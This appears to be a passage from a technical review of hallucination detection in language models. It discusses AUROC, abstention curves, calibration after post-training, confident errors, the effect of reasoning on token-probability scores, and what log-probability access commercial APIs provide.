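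Two detectors with the same AUROC can also be useful for different jobs. Suppose the first scores 60% of the wrong answers below every right answer, but separates the other 40% from right answers no better than chance. The second scores 60% of the right answers above every wrong answer, but separates the rest from wrong answers no better than chance. Both have an AUROC of 0.80. The first could automatically block 60% of the errors without blocking any right answers. The second couldn't, but it could approve 60% of the right answers without review.

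### Choosing a cut-off

If letting a wrong answer through is nine times as bad as flagging a right one, it makes sense to flag any answer with more than a 10% chance of being wrong. The labelled answers used to find that cut-off should come from the same model and the same kind of question that the system will be used on. A cut-off chosen on TriviaQA, where half the answers were wrong, would probably flag far too many answers on a dataset where few are wrong.

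Rare errors also make the cut-off hard to estimate. A hundred labelled CoQA answers would contain about 18 wrong ones. If a detector caught 70% of errors in the long run, the share it caught among those 18 could easily range from about 50% to 90%.

### Abstention curves

A system can decline to answer whenever the detector flags a likely hallucination. An abstention curve, also called an accuracy-rejection curve, plots the accuracy of the remaining answers at every possible detector cut-off.

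The detector in the table gives one point on each curve. On TriviaQA, declining to answer the 45% of questions it flags would raise accuracy from 50.6% to 73%. On CoQA, declining 29% would raise accuracy from 82.3% to 93%. The gain is much larger on TriviaQA, but there was also more room for improvement. A perfect detector that declined the same number of questions would reach 92% on TriviaQA and 100% on CoQA. The detector in the table achieves 55% of the possible gain on TriviaQA and 58% on CoQA, so by this measure it does about equally well on both.

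The rejection scores that Vashurin and colleagues report apply the same idea to a whole curve, and readers again can't tell from a single number where on the curve the gains occur. Ielanskyi and colleagues cite evidence that including rejection rates above 50% can distort comparisons. Those rates also matter little in practice for a system that is supposed to answer most questions.

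## Evidence from tuned, reasoning and commercial models

A log-probability cut-off that works for one version of a model may fail on the next, because further training changes the probabilities as well as the answers. Most experiments so far used open models with well under 100 billion parameters, and many had the model answer in a few words. The assistants people use have had a lot of post-training and often reason at length before they answer. They also tend to run on a company's servers, where outsiders get only whatever log-probabilities the company chooses to return.

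### Calibration and ranking after post-training

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites work showing that pretrained models are well calibrated and that post-training harms their calibration. This work includes OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, the usual early reference on the problem. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds that post-training harms calibration even when accuracy improves.

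*BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much post-training worsens calibration in open models. It scored confidence as the arithmetic mean of the answer's token probabilities and reported expected calibration error, which sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighted by bin size. The developers of OLMo 2 7B released a copy after each stage of post-training, so its error can be compared across stages. On TriviaQA, the error was 0.163 after supervised fine-tuning (imitating example responses), 0.196 after training on preferences between responses, and 0.212 after reinforcement learning. When the base model rescored the final version's answers, the error was only 0.027.

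Nakkiran and colleagues attribute more of the miscalibration to the later training stages. They compared Mistral 7B with two post-trained versions and found that the one trained on preferences was badly miscalibrated, while the base model and the version with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated. Their theory predicts this, since supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss as pretraining. But they measured confidence by sampling answers and grouping them by meaning, so the two studies may disagree partly because they measured different things.

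Poor calibration doesn't necessarily make a detector worse. Suppose a model answers equal numbers of easy and hard questions, and gets 80% of the easy ones right and 40% of the hard ones. The table shows three invented sets of confidence scores for the same answers.

| Version | Confidence, easy | Confidence, hard | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.71 |
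| Tuned, ranking kept | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.34 | 0.71 |
| Tuned, ranking lost | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

With the second set of scores, a cut-off of 0.6 carried over from the base model would flag nothing, but a new cut-off of 0.95 would work as well as the old one did. The third set has a slightly lower calibration error but is useless for detection. *CALIBER* (2026) similarly warns that methods that improve only calibration error or only AUROC can make the other worse.

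Most of the evidence suggests tuned models are closer to the second row than the third. *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh, 2024) tested 14 chat models on five multiple-choice datasets, using the probability of the letter the model chose. Most were clearly overconfident, but the AUROC was still 0.855 for GPT-4 Turbo, 0.817 for Llama 3 70B and 0.757 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. It was only 0.518 for Falcon 7B, which got 29% of the questions right. Across the models, AUROC rose with accuracy (a correlation of 0.83), but calibration error did not correlate significantly with accuracy.

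Multiple choice is an easy case for log-probabilities because the answer is a single letter, so its wording can't vary. But Gabriel and Wang got useful rankings for open-ended questions on three models, all of which were also tuned.

Tan and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison of tuned and base models' probabilities for the same open-ended answers. They report the Brier score, the mean squared gap between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), which depends on both calibration and ranking. On TriviaQA, rescaling the tuned Llama 3.1 8B's probabilities with a temperature fitted to labelled answers cut the calibration error from 0.173 to 0.023 and the Brier score from 0.209 to 0.170. The base model, scoring the same answers, had a calibration error of 0.031 and a Brier score of 0.172. Since calibration was about equal after rescaling, the similar Brier scores suggest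 that both models' probabilities separated right from wrong answers about equally well. The result was the same for OLMo 2, but for Qwen2.5 7B the base model's probabilities were slightly better.

Their test of selective answering is less informative. Rejecting answers below a fixed confidence gave higher accuracy with the base-calibrated scores than with the tuned model's own, at every cut-off from 0.5 to 0.95. But the base-calibrated scores are lower, so the same cut-off rejects more answers, which would raise accuracy even if both sets of scores ranked the answers identically.

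A commercial model can also be recalibrated without labelled answers. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) uses questions on which a tuned model and a base model choose the same option, and adjusts a temperature until their probabilities match. With Gemma 3 12B as the base model, this reduced GPT-4o's calibration error from 21.2% to 7.0%. The method works only for multiple choice, and rescaling adds little information about which answers are wrong.

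The chat format also causes problems. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* notes that tuned models usually start with a conversational word such as "Certainly" or "Sure", and that earlier work found their first-token probabilities poorly aligned with accuracy. A first-token score therefore needs a prompt that makes the model begin with the answer, or a reliable way to skip the opening words. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* describes a finding that tuned models are more confident in an answer presented as their own output than in the same answer supplied by the user. Anyone scoring stored answers should therefore always present them in the same role.

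### Confident errors on questions the model can answer

Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for errors that a model makes with high certainty even though it can answer the question. They selected questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, without source passages, that the model answered correctly and consistently in one greedy answer and five samples. Then they asked the questions again after distracting text. In one version, a child asks for help with a school project. In the other, two students, Alice and Bob, are taking a test, and the text contains a few deliberate mistakes. If the greedy answer was now wrong, they counted it as a hallucination despite knowledge.

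They measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the first meaningful token of the answer, the gap between the probabilities of the two likeliest tokens, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the cut-off that best separated equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers still fell on the confident side of the cut-off. With the child prompt, about 20% of the base Mistral 7B's errors had a probability above the best cut-off, 0.5, while about 20% of the instruction-tuned version's errors had a probability of 0.9 or more. Certainty on wrong answers was at least as high for Gemma 2 27B as for the 9-billion-parameter version, so a larger model didn't remove the problem, at least over this range.

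With a cut-off of 0.9, a system built on the tuned Mistral would miss about one in five of these errors. A higher cut-off would catch more of them but would also flag more correct answers, many of which had low certainty even though the model could reliably answer the plain question.

Any imperfect detector misses some errors at its best cut-off, so the 10% to 40% range isn't by itself evidence of a special kind of error. If the scores of right and wrong answers followed two bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.80 would miss 28% of errors. The overlap between errors under the two distracting prompts is better evidence, because it suggests that some questions produce confident errors repeatedly. With Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, 27% of the questions with a confident error under either prompt had one under both, compared with 4% for randomly chosen sets of errors of the same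 size. For the tuned version, the figures were 19% and 7%.

Simhi and colleagues provoked these errors with unusual prompts, so the rates don't measure what share of all wrong answers are confident. The design also leaves out common falsehoods that the model has learned as true. The rate could be higher or lower on ordinary questions.

Simhi and colleagues also tested three scores as safeguards. Measuring the diversity of sampled answers missed more of these errors than first-token probability or predictive entropy. They drew the samples with the distracting text still in place. Because the model had answered the plain questions correctly, asking again without that text should expose many of the errors, but it would require a second query and wouldn't help with errors caused by a lack of knowledge.

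### Nearly certain answers after reasoning

Reasoning can make a model more confident in a wrong answer because the final answer repeats a conclusion it has already written. Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*, give the example of a model that wrongly says the Earth is closest to the Sun in summer (it's closest in early January). Suppose the model gives "summer" a probability of 0.6 (log-probability −0.51) when it answers directly. If it first writes out several steps and concludes that the date falls in summer, the probability of "summer" in the final answer might be 0.99 (log-probability −0.01). The model may have been uncertain when it first reached that conclusion, but a score computed from the final answer leaves out that uncertainty.

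In their first experiment, Cheng and colleagues had models answer multiple-choice questions both directly and after step-by-step reasoning. The AUROCs below use the probabilities of the answer tokens. ARC-Challenge has difficult science questions, and MMLU covers many academic subjects.

| Model | Dataset | Accuracy, direct / reasoned | AUROC, direct / reasoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | ARC-Challenge | 90.5% / 97.7% | 0.86 / 0.77 |
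| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | MMLU | 80.8% / 91.6% | 0.80 / 0.76 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | ARC-Challenge | 67.4% / 87.9% | 0.78 / 0.70 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | MMLU | 54.6% / 77.4% | 0.72 / 0.64 |

Reasoning improved the answers but made the remaining errors harder to detect. Llama made only about 27 errors on ARC-Challenge after reasoning, so that AUROC is noisy, but AUROC also fell on MMLU, which has 14,042 questions. Some of the decline may occur because reasoning corrects the mistakes that were easiest to detect, which would lower AUROC even if the final tokens were no more certain than before.

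The main experiment tested eight detectors on four models, with three ways of prompting for reasoning, using three sets of questions and a news summarization task. AUROC fell in 440 of 768 comparisons (57%), but this count does not measure how large the falls were.

The results for perplexity depended heavily on how answers were labelled as correct or incorrect. Its AUROC fell in 41 of 48 comparisons when the labels came from text matching, but in only 23 when they came from a measure of semantic consistency. On TriviaQA, it fell in 10 of 12 comparisons with text matching and 3 of 12 with semantic consistency. Reasoning prompts tend to add phrases such as "Based on the above steps" to the answer, which may have made text matching less reliable. So the evidence that reasoning weakens token probabilities is fairly good for multiple choice but much less consistent for open-ended factual questions.

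Cheng and colleagues conclude that methods based on several samples held up better, though the difference in their counts is small. Two such methods got worse in 48 and 56 of 96 comparisons, compared with 64 for perplexity and 68 for a version of SelfCheckGPT that prompts a model to judge the answer. Reasoning also reduced or removed the usual advantage of the more elaborate detectors over perplexity.

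### Scoring the reasoning instead

If the final answer only repeats a conclusion, a detector can instead score the tokens that led to it. In *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026) measured uncertainty at every token of the reasoning. They summarized each series by its average over the early, middle and late parts, its slope, and how closely it followed a straight line. They then used a logistic regression on these summaries to predict whether the final answer was right.

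Across five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, the AUROC was 0.73 to 0.81 on grade-school mathematics and 0.52 to 0.80 on ProntoQA, a set of small logic problems. Uncertainty fell more steeply, and less evenly, in reasoning that ended in a correct answer. With Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics, the method reached 0.78, compared with 0.49 for Self-Certainty, which summarizes the whole text in one number. Some features require access to the model's parameters, but classifiers using a single type of uncertainty, such as plain token entropy, reached up to 0.78.

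The AUROC was already as high as 0.80 after 300 tokens, so a system could in principle stop a bad attempt and restart it. But grade-school problems are short, so 300 tokens may have been most of the solution for some of the models.

How a model was trained affects which part of its reasoning is informative. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, trained three copies of Qwen2.5 7B Instruct on the same mixture of mathematics problems, each with a different method. The first learned to imitate a larger model's correct solutions. The second was trained by reinforcement learning based on whether its answers were right. The third generated its own solutions and learned to match the larger model's token probabilities on them, a method called on-policy distillation.

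They first measured how sharply each model's probabilities were concentrated just before it began to reason. Averaged over four benchmarks, the AUROC for predicting whether the model would solve a problem was 0.59 for the original, 0.53 for the imitation-trained copy, 0.32 for the reinforcement-trained copy and 0.64 for the distilled copy. On MATH500, the largest of the four benchmarks, the reinforcement-trained copy's AUROC was 0.26, so it was usually more confident on the problems it went on to fail. Its confidence became informative later, once the reasoning had settled on an approach. The distilled copy's confidence was useful early on, but towards the end higher confidence could predict failure instead.

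A score averaged over all the reasoning can therefore help with one model and hurt with another that shares its origin. When Li, Du and colleagues kept only the 10% of each model's solutions with the highest confidence and took a majority vote, accuracy rose from 57.4% to 62.8% for the reinforcement-trained copy. It fell from 59.8% to 54.4% for the imitation-trained copy and from 58.5% to 53.5% for the distilled one.

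In *Probability is Not Enough*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) run a second model on the same reasoning and, instead of averaging, count the tokens at which the two models' next-token probabilities differ strongly. Confidence falls linearly from 0.95 with no such tokens to 0.05 with ten. Across eight models and four mathematics benchmarks, this method's calibration error averaged 13.0%, compared with 32.7% to 42.4% for scores that combined the token probabilities or entropies of the whole text.

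For Qwen2.5 7B, the calibration error of the mean token probability was about 45% both on MATH-500, where the model got 76% right, and on a 2024 competition set, where it got 13% right. This makes sense if the researchers balanced right and wrong solutions and the model gave nearly all of them a confidence of around 0.95. Low calibration error would not by itself show that a score can detect wrong answers, because on a balanced set a constant confidence of 0.5 would have no calibration error and detect nothing. Accuracy fell almost steadily as the number of disagreements rose, which is more relevant to detection.

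*TrAC* (2026) combines both sources of evidence. After the model finishes reasoning, the method prompts it for a short answer, checks whether this matches the original answer, and records the new answer's token log-probabilities. A trained classifier then combines the match result and log-probabilities with a summary of the reasoning.

Grünefeld and colleagues used problems whose solutions take several steps, as did both of these 2026 studies of mathematical reasoning. Their results may not carry over to cases where the model misreads a source passage, or to trivia, where it may either remember a name or not.

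### What commercial services return

A detector needs access to the probabilities to use these scores. Shapiro and colleagues write that most modern services and serving tools return them for up to about 20 candidates per token. That seems too optimistic for commercial services, since only one of the three model families in Hsiao's comparison still offered the probabilities.

Access to token probabilities has also changed over time. In 2024, Liu and colleagues wrote that ChatGPT gave no direct access to the likelihood of input or output tokens, but that same year Plaut and colleagues obtained answer probabilities for two GPT models through OpenAI's developer service. OpenAI reportedly no longer returns these probabilities when a model reasons, so developers may now have to choose between getting better answers and getting probabilities they can use to check the answers.

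Being limited to the log-probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens matters much less than having no access to log-probabilities. In tests on 12 models, Shapiro and colleagues found that the 20 most likely tokens accounted for 95% to 99.7% of the probability. Their detector's macro-F1 was 0.635 with five candidates per token, 0.658 with ten and 0.670 with 20, so most of the benefit came from the first few candidates.

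Models with downloadable weights don't have these limits, and they also provide log-probabilities for the prompt. If the developer has released the base version too, researchers can use it to rescore the tuned model's answers, as in Tan and colleagues' method.

Open models can also score text from a closed one. Li, Liu and colleagues treated DeepSeek-V3.2 as a black box and counted disagreements between two other models that read its solutions. Combining this count with DeepSeek's stated confidence reduced the calibration error from 32–40% to 14–16%. The method requires the full text of the reasoning, and the probabilities come from the two reading models, which may not have the same gaps in knowledge as the model that wrote the solutions.

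Gabriel and Wang suggest recording first-token confidence in live question-answering systems and sending low-scoring answers to a search system, a fact-checker or a person. They recommend using questions from the intended subject area to choose the cut-off, and reporting both the error rate and the share of questions answered at several cut-offs. But they tested the score only on benchmarks, and none of the other results described here comes from a live service, so it's unclear how many false alarms these scores would raise on users' real questions.
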